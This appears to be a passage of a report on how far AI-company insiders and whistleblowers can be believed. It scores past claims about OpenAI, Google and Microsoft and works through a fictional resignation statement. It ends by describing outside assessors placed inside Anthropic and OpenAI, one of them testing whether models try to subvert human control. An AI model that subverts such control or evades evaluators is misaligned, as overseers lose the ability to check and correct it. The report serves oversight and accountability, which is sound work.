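Evidence about the wider press is suggestive. Brookings notes that a 2023 *New York Times* guide to the people behind the AI movement included no women. If women made up a quarter of the eligible people, a list of ten chosen without regard to gender would contain no women about 6% of the time. Luba Kassova, in a *Guardian* article excerpted by Simon Fraser University, found that men made up more than 75% of the OpenAI employees who signed the letter for Sam Altman's return. She notes that this matches the share of men in AI teams generally, so some of the imbalance among quoted experts comes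 from hiring rather than reporters' prejudice.

The best test would compare reactions to the same claim from different speakers, and warnings about misinformation come closest. Gebru and her co-authors warned in 2020 that people could use language models to spread falsehoods about elections or Covid-19. In 2023 Hinton told the *New York Times* that people might soon be unable to know what was true, and his warning made headlines around the world. The Daily Dot quotes a reader who complained that Hinton's concerns were the same ones Google had silenced Gebru's team for raising. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the public had been introduced to ChatGPT between the two warnings.

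Gender also doesn't explain the Senate hearing, where Josh Hawley put all his questions to Toner. Prejudice probably made some people slower to listen to Gebru, given the abuse she received online after leaving Google, but no one knows how much of the difference in reception it explains. An experimenter could find out more by showing readers the same resignation statement under different names and photographs and asking how far they believed it.

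### Funding and company messaging

Safety insiders have wealthy backers and, if the reports about Coxon's publicist are right, professional help with the press. Ethics insiders have had backers too, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, which helped fund the research institute Gebru founded in December 2021. Google and Microsoft had also sponsored workshops on fairness in machine learning since 2016. But researchers were studying those companies' products, so they could depend on that support least when they had something damaging to report.

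Money helps people stay in public view for years, but it doesn't explain very well how the public first receives them. Hinton needed no publicist, and Gebru gathered thousands of signatures within days without one.

A better explanation is that safety insiders' forecasts agree with what AI companies say about themselves. A researcher who warns that AI will soon surpass humans is repeating what Altman and Amodei tell investors and senators, so a reporter can easily find an executive to confirm it. Gebru and her co-authors argued that language models imitate text without understanding it and that companies should think harder before building larger ones, which no company selling language models wanted to confirm. One Google employee told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to the company's search and advertising businesses.

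Another Google researcher's experience supports this explanation over prejudice, at least as a reason for suppressing research. Nicholas Carlini complained in an internal email that company lawyers had altered a different paper on large language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's technology. He is a man, and his paper was not about race or gender. But Google didn't push him out, so its treatment of Gebru needs a further explanation, whether that is her email, her history of complaints or who she was.

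When executives agree with safety insiders, they usually agree with forecasts that AI will be powerful and dangerous, and seldom with claims about their own company's conduct, such as that it cut short a test. Companies dispute safety insiders' claims about their conduct as firmly as Google disputed Gebru's. A listener who finds safety insiders more credible because executives agree with them should therefore check which claims the executives have agreed with.

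### Before and after ChatGPT

When Gebru left Google, hardly anyone outside the field had used a large language model. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost exactly two years later, and Hinton left five months after that. By then his listeners had seen for themselves that a computer could hold a conversation. The week Hinton left, Fortune reported that the White House had called in the heads of the leading AI companies and that European lawmakers were speeding up their work on new rules.

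In December 2020, before ChatGPT, Amodei left OpenAI and Gebru left Google. Several colleagues who shared Amodei's concerns about safety went with him to found Anthropic, but their departure made far less news than hers. This was surely in part because they had not publicly accused OpenAI of anything, but it probably also mattered that few reporters would have known what to ask about the control of superintelligence.

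Timing also helped ethics insiders to some extent. By 2024 Mitchell could describe the disputed paper to senators as "now famous". But the people who had warned early about language models benefited less from ChatGPT than Hinton did, partly because their warnings were already two years old, while he was a famous scientist who had just changed his mind.

### Where ethics insiders had the advantage

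In some ways ethics insiders have been easier to believe. When Gebru left, a magazine obtained the disputed draft and described it, and Platformer printed both sides' emails. No safety insider's departure before 2026 gave reporters as good a record.

Outsiders can also check many of the harms that ethics insiders describe. In one example from Gebru's paper, police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his Arabic post saying "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". At Google, her team noticed that Gmail's suggested replies defaulted to "he" for an engineer, which any user could have confirmed by typing a message. People can accept claims like these without trusting Gebru, but when an insider forecasts extinction, they tend to fall back on judging the insider. That may be one reason stories about safety insiders dwell so much on their biographies and lost shares.

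Ethics researchers have sometimes dismissed safety insiders. Gebru wrote before she joined Google that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" and worried instead about arrogance and groupthink among AI researchers. In 2023 others feared that talk of superhuman machines would distract from regulating existing products. They had reason to worry about lawmakers' limited time, but a warning can distract lawmakers and still be true. Hinton made a similar mistake when, asked about Gebru's claims, he compared their importance with that of his own.

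### What Mitchell and Saunders both asked for

Mitchell and Saunders gave the Senate nearly the same testimony on whistleblowing. Saunders said employees can't tell which part of government would understand their concern or be able to act on it. Mitchell said she had to teach herself which disclosures would break a confidentiality agreement, and wished there had been an agency she could call with a hypothetical question. She described a potential whistleblower as "you and you alone" against a rich company's lawyers.

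Both also wanted outsiders to test AI models. Saunders was thinking of biological weapons and cyberattacks. Mitchell wanted to know how well a system works for particular people in particular situations, because companies have an incentive to report only that it works. One independent team with access to a model could test for both. Mitchell also suggested letting government staff work inside the companies under confidentiality agreements.

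The differences between Mitchell and Saunders would matter in drafting a law. Mitchell wanted government to set goals, such as proof that a system is fair or secure, and warned against rules on how developers build it. Banning a model from inferring gender, for example, could stop a developer from checking whether it discriminates by gender. Saunders wanted requirements that take effect when tests show a model is dangerously capable. A legislator could adopt both approaches, but a law with only Saunders's trigger would not cover a biased system that isn't especially capable.

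California's SB 53 protects reports of danger only if they concern catastrophic risks, which are much closer to Saunders's fears than to Mitchell's. The proposed federal act would also cover breaches of federal law, so it could protect an employee who reported a hiring model that illegally rejects Black applicants. Neither would have protected Gebru when she lost her job over a research paper, because both cover reports to officials or within a company, and she wanted to publish.

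## How earlier insider claims have held up

Some insider claims about AI companies are now old enough to check. The table lists eleven that are at least two years old and specific enough that later evidence could count against them. It omits remarks such as Jan Leike's line about shiny products, because no record could disprove them.

The claims in the table are not a random sample. Seven are often-repeated claims by OpenAI insiders. People tend to repeat claims that turned out well, so those seven alone would probably make insiders look more reliable than they are. The table therefore also includes three well-known failures and a Microsoft engineer's complaint about a product already in use. It leaves out the claim, confirmed by documents, that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened people's equity, because that claim was about contracts rather than AI.

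"Confirmed" means the company admitted the claim, or records or tests independent of the speaker show it to be true. "Partly confirmed" means good evidence supports the core of the claim, but an important part is still in dispute. "Open" means the evidence can't settle the claim, or the claim is a prediction whose date hasn't arrived.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Kind | Company's reply | Later evidence | Verdict |
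| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, November 2016 | AI will outperform radiologists within five years | Forecast | None known | Hospitals still needed more radiologists in 2025 | Wrong |
| Blake Lemoine, Google, June 2022 | The chatbot LaMDA is sentient | Appraisal | Google reviewed the claim and rejected it | His transcript fits a system that imitates people | Wrong |
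| Anonymous sources on OpenAI, November 2023 | A letter about a dangerous breakthrough contributed to Sam Altman's removal | Observation, second-hand | OpenAI declined to comment | A director and the company's review gave other reasons | Wrong about the cause |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft, March 2024 | An image generator makes violent and sexual pictures from innocent prompts | Observation | Microsoft said it would address staff concerns | Reporters got similar pictures | Confirmed |
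| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | His safety team was short of computing power | Observation | Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do | Other staff agree, but no usage records are public | Partly confirmed |
| Helen Toner, OpenAI, May 2024 | Altman withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it | Observation and appraisal | New directors rejected her account | Sworn testimony from three other insiders | Partly confirmed |
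| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, June 2024 | Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval | Observation, second-hand | Microsoft denied it | Microsoft later admitted it | Confirmed |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, June 2024 | There is a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 | Forecast | A general defence of its safety record | The date hasn't passed | Open |
| Anonymous OpenAI staff, July 2024 | OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week | Observation | Stressful, but no corners cut | OpenAI accepted that time was tight | Partly confirmed |
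| William Saunders, OpenAI, September 2024 | Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Observation | No specific reply known | Other signs of weak security | Open |
| William Saunders, OpenAI, September 2024 | AGI could come in as little as three years | Forecast | Altman has made similar forecasts | The period ends in September 2027 | Open |

Jones's claim was the easiest to check because other people could test it themselves. He had tested Microsoft's Copilot Designer in his spare time and found that ordinary prompts could produce disturbing images. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and the US Federal Trade Commission. CNBC's reporters entered some of the same prompts and got similar results, and Microsoft blocked several of the prompts within days.

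### GPT-4 in India

Kokotajlo's claim about India looked much weaker at first because it was second-hand, he had never worked at Microsoft, and Microsoft denied it, as Platformer reported.

But traces of a test were already public. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have used Bing's new chatbot months earlier. One user had complained about it on Microsoft's forum on 23 November 2022. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020. The complaint showed that Microsoft was running a test in the right country at about the right time, but it couldn't show which model the company was using or whether the safety board had approved it.

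The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the model was GPT-4 and that the joint board had not approved the test. According to Windows Central's summary of the article, one of OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. *The New Yorker* investigated again in April 2026, using more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises its findings, including that Microsoft first denied the test and then confirmed it.

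The second-hand claim was right, even though the man who made it had no direct access and a large company flatly denied it. Anyone who dismissed the claim as hearsay in 2024, or treated the denial as conclusive, would have been mistaken.

But the confirmed facts are less damaging to OpenAI than the claim first seemed. *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. The test therefore reflects badly on Microsoft, and on a safety board that one of its two members could ignore. The main criticism of OpenAI is that Altman did not tell the directors.

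### What Toner said about Altman

In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said Altman had spent years withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She gave the launch of ChatGPT as an example: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She said the directors took a long time to act because Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation.

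OpenAI had already commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 the company published a summary, but not the full findings. According to the summary, the board removed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The summary also said that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

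Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, cited this review when they rejected Toner's account. But the published summary doesn't address whether Altman told the directors the truth, so they could have lost trust in him because he lied or because they misunderstood him. Taylor and Summers also answered her point about ChatGPT by saying that OpenAI had launched it as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. That may explain why Altman didn't think to mention the launch, but it doesn't contradict what she said.

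Better evidence came in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Tasha McCauley, who had voted with Toner to remove Altman, described lies and resistance to oversight. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said in a deposition quoted by Piedmont Exedra. Ilya Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to RTÉ. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, worried that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another".

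These are general complaints, and the witnesses were not fully independent. McCauley and Toner had sat on the same board, for example, and Sutskever had used screenshots from Murati. Musk's lawyers also chose which evidence to present, and Musk owns a competing AI company.

Two narrower accusations are more useful. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. She testified that he was not telling the truth. The other accusation comes from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from the book, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved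 only one.

If both accounts are accurate, Altman twice overstated a safety clearance, each time to different people. That would be much more worrying than failing to mention a product launch. It is also easier to check, because the joint board's approvals and the lawyers' advice should exist in writing.

Altman denied the charge under oath. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella also doubted the directors' reasons. He said he couldn't get a straight answer from them at the time and suggested that jealousy or poor communication might have played a part, according to California Insider. He was not in the board's meetings, but the directors' refusal to explain themselves in 2023 gave him good reason to be suspicious.

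OpenAI won the case when the judge adopted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reports. The outcome doesn't show that Toner was wrong. Musk had accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), and his lawyers brought up Altman's honesty mostly to make the jury doubt Altman's testimony.

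Toner's claim that the board was often uninformed is now well supported. People who worked closely with Altman have supported, under oath, her claim that he lied, but lying requires intent, and he denies it. A fair reader could find the pattern convincing, but the public evidence only partly confirms her account.

### Computing power, test schedules and security

Leike's claim was more modest than many retellings of it. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do. Hetzner wrote that Leike had concluded management had no intention of giving the team what it had promised, a claim about motives that Leike didn't make in his posts. OpenAI could disprove that stronger claim without addressing what Leike wrote.

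Several people have supported him. Saunders told the Senate under oath that the team's leaders had struggled to get resources. According to thezvi, Leopold Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI broke its promise of a fifth of its computing power and had used that promise to recruit people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to a fifth and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

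But Leike, Saunders and Aschenbrenner all worked on the same team, and some of *Fortune*'s sources may have too. John Schulman, who took over the work, was satisfied with the support he got. OpenAI has not published a monthly record of the chips each team used, which would settle the matter.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified at Musk's trial that the company became more focused on products while she was there, and that it told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team. Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony also puts the end of Leike's Superalignment team in late 2024, but OpenAI had disbanded that team by May of that year. Either Campbell or the reporter probably confused the two events. The error is small, but it would lead anyone looking for the relevant emails to search the wrong months.

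The claim about GPT-4o's tests came from three anonymous people who spoke to the *Washington Post*. They said the safety team felt pressure to finish a new set of tests for catastrophic risks by a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had already set. One said, "We basically failed at the process," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The company had sent invitations to the launch party before testing began.

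OpenAI admitted the launch was stressful for its team but insisted that it had not cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. A company representative said in the Sun Journal that he had realised in April that time would be short and had agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version that the team had already tested. He said the team had also held dry runs and arranged for human testers in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

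The fallback plan makes the early party invitations look less reckless, because the company could have held a launch even if the new version had failed. None of the quoted staff mentioned the plan, perhaps because they didn't know about it. Both sides agree that the schedule was tight but disagree about whether a week of well-prepared testing was enough.

Similar complaints followed in 2025, when testers told the *Financial Times* that they sometimes had less than a week to test new models. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testing of GPT-4 had lasted six months. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests faster, which is plausible but doesn't dispute the shorter schedule.

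Saunders's claim that he or hundreds of other engineers could have stolen GPT-4 has less direct support. It fits other evidence that OpenAI's security was weak: a hacker got into its internal messaging system in 2023, Aschenbrenner wrote to the board about poor security, and the company later restricted which projects staff could see. But the hacker reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models, and a company may tighten its rules without having been as careless as Saunders said. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the weaknesses he described. He is probably right that the models were poorly protected, since he said so under oath and OpenAI could have contradicted him from its records, but he is the only source for the figure of "hundreds".

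A new lawsuit may eventually produce more evidence. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it "endangered the public", according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Bonta as writing that the company "disregarded red flags and failed to keep its models secure". This sounds much like Saunders's claims, but so far it is only an allegation. If it rests partly on what former employees told the state, it shouldn't count as independent support for their claims.

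### Forecasts

Saunders's forecast that AGI could plausibly come in as little as three years would be hard to prove wrong, because if no such system exists in September 2027, he can fairly reply that he only called it plausible. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Nobody has yet shown that a system meets that definition, though AI has advanced faster since he spoke than almost every forecaster expected.

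Saunders's supporting example, o1's gold-medal score in a programming competition, was inexact. OpenAI announced that a version of o1 with extra training had scored in the 49th percentile under the contest's rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. It reached the gold-medal mark only when OpenAI let it submit 10,000. An OpenAI system did reach that mark under the normal rules in August 2025, about a year after Saunders made the claim.

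Kokotajlo's forecast is easier to score because he gave a number. He told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2027. No single outcome can prove a 50% forecast wrong, but the forecast can still be compared with someone else's. Suppose a colleague had said 10%. If AGI arrives by 2027, Kokotajlo will have given the true outcome five times as much probability as his colleague did. If it doesn't, the colleague will have given the true outcome 1.8 times as much probability as Kokotajlo did (90% against 50%).

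His longest track record comes from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario he published in August 2021. He foresaw training runs costing $100 million, broad American controls on exports of AI chips, and models that improve their answers by reasoning in steps. He also underestimated some developments and overestimated others. He expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was beating most human players by November 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into ideological territories, which has not happened on nearly the scale he described.

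Kokotajlo's scenario has an impressive record for 2021, when hardly anyone was making such detailed predictions. But he wrote it before he joined OpenAI, so its record is evidence that he is a good forecaster, not that working at an AI company makes people good at forecasting.

In April 2025, a year after leaving OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* with four co-authors. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. His group later estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by November 2025 his own estimate was "around 2030". He deserves credit for revising his forecast publicly. A fair account of his views would include both that revision and how fast AI improved in 2026.

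Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows that even great expertise in AI doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about its effects. In November 2016, while working at Google and the University of Toronto, he told a conference that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In 2025, the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He knew what neural networks could learn, but his forecast also depended on what radiologists' work involves, and he had no special knowledge of that.

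### Lemoine's chatbot and the letter about a breakthrough

In 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began talking to LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, to find out whether it used hateful language. He came to believe it was a person. The *Washington Post* told his story in June 2022, and he published a long transcript in which LaMDA's replies described having feelings and fearing being turned off. Google said ethicists and engineers had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence didn't support them. It fired him in July for breaking its rules on confidential information.

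Lemoine was an excellent witness by the usual tests. He had used the system when outsiders couldn't, he lost his job, and he published his evidence. Nobody seriously doubted that he was sincere.

The transcript had almost no bearing on Lemoine's conclusion that LaMDA was sentient. Google had trained LaMDA on human conversation, so it would probably talk about its feelings whether or not it had any. It also said that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, which it did not have. When the *Post*'s reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that she had treated it like a robot, but this suggests that the chatbot gave people whatever answer their questions invited.

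Lemoine asserted that LaMDA was sentient, but his evidence gave almost no reason to think so. Nobody can prove that it wasn't, because there is no accepted test for sentience. Lemoine's job had qualified him to report what the chatbot wrote, but deciding whether those words showed sentience required a theory of consciousness. He said he had reached his conclusion as a priest and not as a scientist.

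The other claim that did not hold up concerns Altman's removal. In November 2023 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The sources described the letter as one of several reasons for the firing. Reuters had not seen the letter and didn't say whether its sources worked for OpenAI. The story spread quickly, along with the name of the project, Q*.

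Hetzner reports that Toner later disputed the idea that a technical advance had frightened the directors, and WilmerHale's findings support her account. She had little reason to lie, since an alarming discovery would have made the board's decision look more responsible. The research was real and seems to have led to o1. Researchers may well have been worried about it and may have written a letter. The sources, or the people they had spoken to, appear to have used that worry to explain the board's decision without knowing the reasons for it.

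### Base rates from other workplaces

Too few insider claims about AI companies can be checked to show how often insiders are right, but there is more data on other employers. NAVEX, the hotline company whose records Stubben and Welch studied, publishes an annual benchmark. In recent years, the median company has substantiated about 40% to 46% of the reports it investigated. The figure for anonymous reports is a little over a third.

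The lower figure for anonymous reports can have causes other than dishonesty. An investigator often can't ask an anonymous employee which meeting or document they meant, and a true report may go unconfirmed without that detail. Employees may also be more willing to give their names when they are surer of their facts.

These figures are a rough guide at best, because a company might readily confirm that a supervisor bullied someone but be much slower to confirm that its chief executive ignored a dangerous test result.

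Suits under the US False Claims Act offer a stricter comparison, because the accused company doesn't decide the outcome. A person who knows of fraud against the government files a suit in secret and gives the evidence to the Justice Department, which decides whether to join. It joins between a fifth and a quarter of these suits. About nine in ten of those bring in money, compared with fewer than one in ten of the rest. Out of 100 suits, then, perhaps 25 would bring in money, made up of 20 of the 22 that the department might join and five of the other 78.

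A suit can fail even if its facts are true. Courts dismiss some because the information was already public, and others because the false statement didn't matter to the government's decision to pay. Companies also settle some weak cases to avoid the expense of a trial. So the share of suits that recover money only approximates the share that are true. Still, a failure rate of three quarters is high, given that the people who sue usually have a lawyer and some documents.

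Someone who knew only that an AI insider had made a specific accusation might reasonably start by giving it a 25% to 45% chance of being true, and then look at the evidence. Those odds don't justify believing every whistleblower, but they are much too high to ignore when the accusation is serious.

### What eleven claims can show

Six of the seven observations in the table now have a verdict other than "open", and five of those six were at least partly right. If the six were a random sample of all insider observations, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share that are at least partly right would run from 36% to more than 99%, which is compatible with insiders being wrong most of the time.

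The result also depends on how a reader scores partly confirmed claims. If they count as failures, two of the six claims held up. The claims are also not a random sample. Eight of the eleven concern OpenAI, so they give almost no information about Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose former staff have made fewer checkable accusations.

Luck has affected which claims anyone could check. Murati and Sutskever testified about Altman's honesty because Musk, a billionaire with a grievance and a rival company, sued OpenAI. A former employee's equally accurate claim about a company that nobody sues could go unverified for decades. The record also omits claims that reporters investigated and dropped, some of which were presumably false.

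The forecasts show even less. Only Hinton's has a verdict, and the other two will have to wait until late 2027.

A few cases can still disprove a general rule. The test in India shows that hearsay can have value and that a company's flat denial doesn't always settle a question. Insiders don't always deserve belief either, even when they have direct access and make a large sacrifice to speak, as Lemoine's case shows.

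To estimate how often insiders are right, a researcher would have to record every specific claim when an insider makes it, along with the evidence that would confirm or refute it. Two people could then independently score each claim after two years. The public statements, court filings and testimony of 2026 would already make a much larger sample than eleven.

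## How to check an insider's account

A committee aide or reporter usually can't wait two years to see whether an insider was right. But either of them can often find out within days which parts of an account deserve belief:

1. Split the account into observations, appraisals and forecasts.
2. Ask how the speaker knows each thing, and who told them if they did not see it.
3. Ask what contracts the speaker has signed and which subjects they cover.
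4. Look for a document, or for a second witness on another team who did not hear the story from the first.
5. Put each specific claim to the company and give it time to answer.
6. Find out who funds the speaker and who is arranging the publicity, and disclose both.

The order of these steps can matter. A reporter who contacts the company before asking about the source's contracts may expose the source to a lawsuit, and one who looks for documents before separating factual claims from opinions can waste time trying to confirm the opinions.

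### A resignation statement, sentence by sentence

Ruth, a fictional researcher who tested models at a fictional AI company for two years, posts this statement:

> I am leaving because this company no longer takes safety seriously. In March, managers cancelled the second round of biological weapons tests on our new model and released it eleven days later. A colleague in security told me the model's safeguards had already failed in an outside trial. Most of the people I worked with are frightened. If nothing changes, a system like this one will be beyond human control by 2030.

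An aide should spend most of their time on the second and third sentences, though a news story would probably quote the first and last.

Ruth tells the aide she was in the meeting on 14 March when managers cancelled the tests. Her confidentiality agreement covers test results but not schedules, and she never signed a non-disparagement agreement. She won't name the colleague in security.

The aide starts with a 35% chance that the accusation is true, the middle of the rough range that hotline reports and fraud suits suggest. A release manager on another team, who has never discussed the matter with Ruth, also remembers the cancellation. Suppose there was an 80% chance he would say so if it happened and a 10% chance if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 8, and the aide should now be 81% confident that the accusation is true.

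The aide then asks the company whether it cancelled the tests on 14 March. The company confirms that it did and explains that an outside laboratory had already run an equivalent trial, a defence that Ruth left out.

A denial would have counted only slightly against her. If companies denied 40% of true accusations and 95% of false ones, the aide's confidence would have fallen from 81% to 64%, still enough to justify asking for the minutes of the meeting.

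The company's answer also makes Ruth's third sentence more important. Her colleague's story could be true only if there was an outside trial, and the company has now confirmed that there was one. If the aide thought such a trial had a 50% chance of happening even if the story were false, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the probability that the story is true rises from 35% to 52%. If it is true, the company may have replaced its own tests with a trial that the model failed, which would be much worse than cancelling a test. The aide should ask for the laboratory's report.

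| Ruth's claim | Kind | What the aide found | Weight it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company no longer takes safety seriously | Appraisal | One cancelled round of tests, with an explanation | Little, until the laboratory's report is available |
| Managers cancelled the tests | Observation | A second witness and the company confirm it | Nearly all |
| The safeguards failed in an outside trial | Observation, second-hand | A trial took place, but its result is unknown | About even odds, and the best lead |
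| Most colleagues are frightened | Observation of what others feel | She had talked about it with five friends on her team | Enough to say that five people are frightened |
| AI will be beyond control by 2030 | Forecast | She believed this before she joined | Almost none as inside evidence |

California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so the aide could still strengthen the first claim by checking whether the company promised in its framework to run both rounds itself. If it did, the aide could report that the company broke its own published rule, which is a stronger finding than anything in Ruth's statement.

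Finally, Ruth says that a group campaigning for a pause in AI development has offered her a job, and that its press officer helped to place her statement. The company has admitted cancelling the tests, so these ties don't affect that claim, but they are a reason to ask whether she knew about the laboratory's trial when she wrote the statement. Either way, readers should be told about the job offer, which takes only a sentence. *Fortune* made a similar disclosure when it published *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an essay by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, describing the three as people who help AI whistleblowers speak out.

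### Oaths, subpoenas and newsroom rules

A congressional committee has legal powers that help with these steps. A witness who lies under oath can go to prison, and knowingly lying to a congressional investigation is a federal crime even without an oath. The threat of prosecution mostly deters lies about what a witness observed. A prosecutor could use the company's calendar to show that Ruth had invented the meeting, but would struggle to prove that she lied about her fears for 2030.

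A subpoena would be more useful than an oath in Ruth's case, because it could compel the company to produce the laboratory's report. Legislators can't issue one on their own authority. Nolan reported that Representative Greg Casar promised to send OpenAI a "demand for transparency" after it dismissed three safety researchers. The same week, California's attorney general issued OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity risks. OpenAI could lawfully ignore Casar's demand, but it would have to obey the subpoena or fight it in court.

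A committee can also check an insider's account by subpoenaing documents. The New York City Council compelled Turner to testify, but a subpoena for his 25 pages and Google's internal replies would have tested his claims better.

Reporters can't force anyone to give evidence, but they can offer a source more secrecy than a public hearing can. California's constitution protects a reporter from contempt of court for refusing to name a source. Ruth's colleague in security might therefore talk to a newspaper first, though SB 53 would not protect him from dismissal if the company found out.

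The Associated Press's published standards let its reporters use an anonymous source only for information that is vital to the story, that they can't get on the record, and that the source is in a position to know. The standards exclude anonymous opinion and speculation. The agency could therefore report the colleague's account of the failed trial without naming him, but not his view that the company is reckless. These limits don't apply to named speakers, so a news story could include Jacob Coxon's forecasts without any of the checks that an anonymous observation would need.

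Most newsrooms also expect reporters to seek a reply from anyone they accuse. British broadcasters must normally do so under the code of their regulator, Ofcom, and American newspapers do it by custom. Asking is only useful if the question is specific. A press office will say yes if asked whether the company takes safety seriously, but if a reporter asks whether managers cancelled a test on 14 March, the company has to confirm it, deny it or decline to answer, and readers can learn something from any of these responses.

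Reporters and committees can help each other. For example, a reporter might persuade the security colleague to describe the trial, and a committee that read the story would then know which report to demand.

### Assessors who work inside the companies

Aides and reporters mostly rely on what insiders remember and what companies hand over. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors investigate firsthand.

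On 15 October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments and that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

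OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its main terms. Depending on what an evaluation needs, assessors can see "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. They can also talk to the staff responsible for the work.

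| Assessor | Company | What it can examine | An important limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | Internal tools and data, with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, over four months | It needs OpenAI's involvement to talk to staff who are not on an approved list |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | The first phase covers only that run |
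| Transluce | OpenAI | Selected alignment tests and a handful of models, over six weeks | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce and Apollo Research have the most detailed publication terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce has editorial control and takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions significantly affected its conclusions.

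Apollo Research will publish two reports on similar terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

This last rule, like the fourth step of the procedure, requires corroboration before anyone publishes what one employee said. But it also counts the company as a possible corroborator. If Ruth told Apollo about the cancelled tests and no record of them survived, OpenAI could keep her account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm an account, but not what Ruth had said.

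### What METR found at Anthropic

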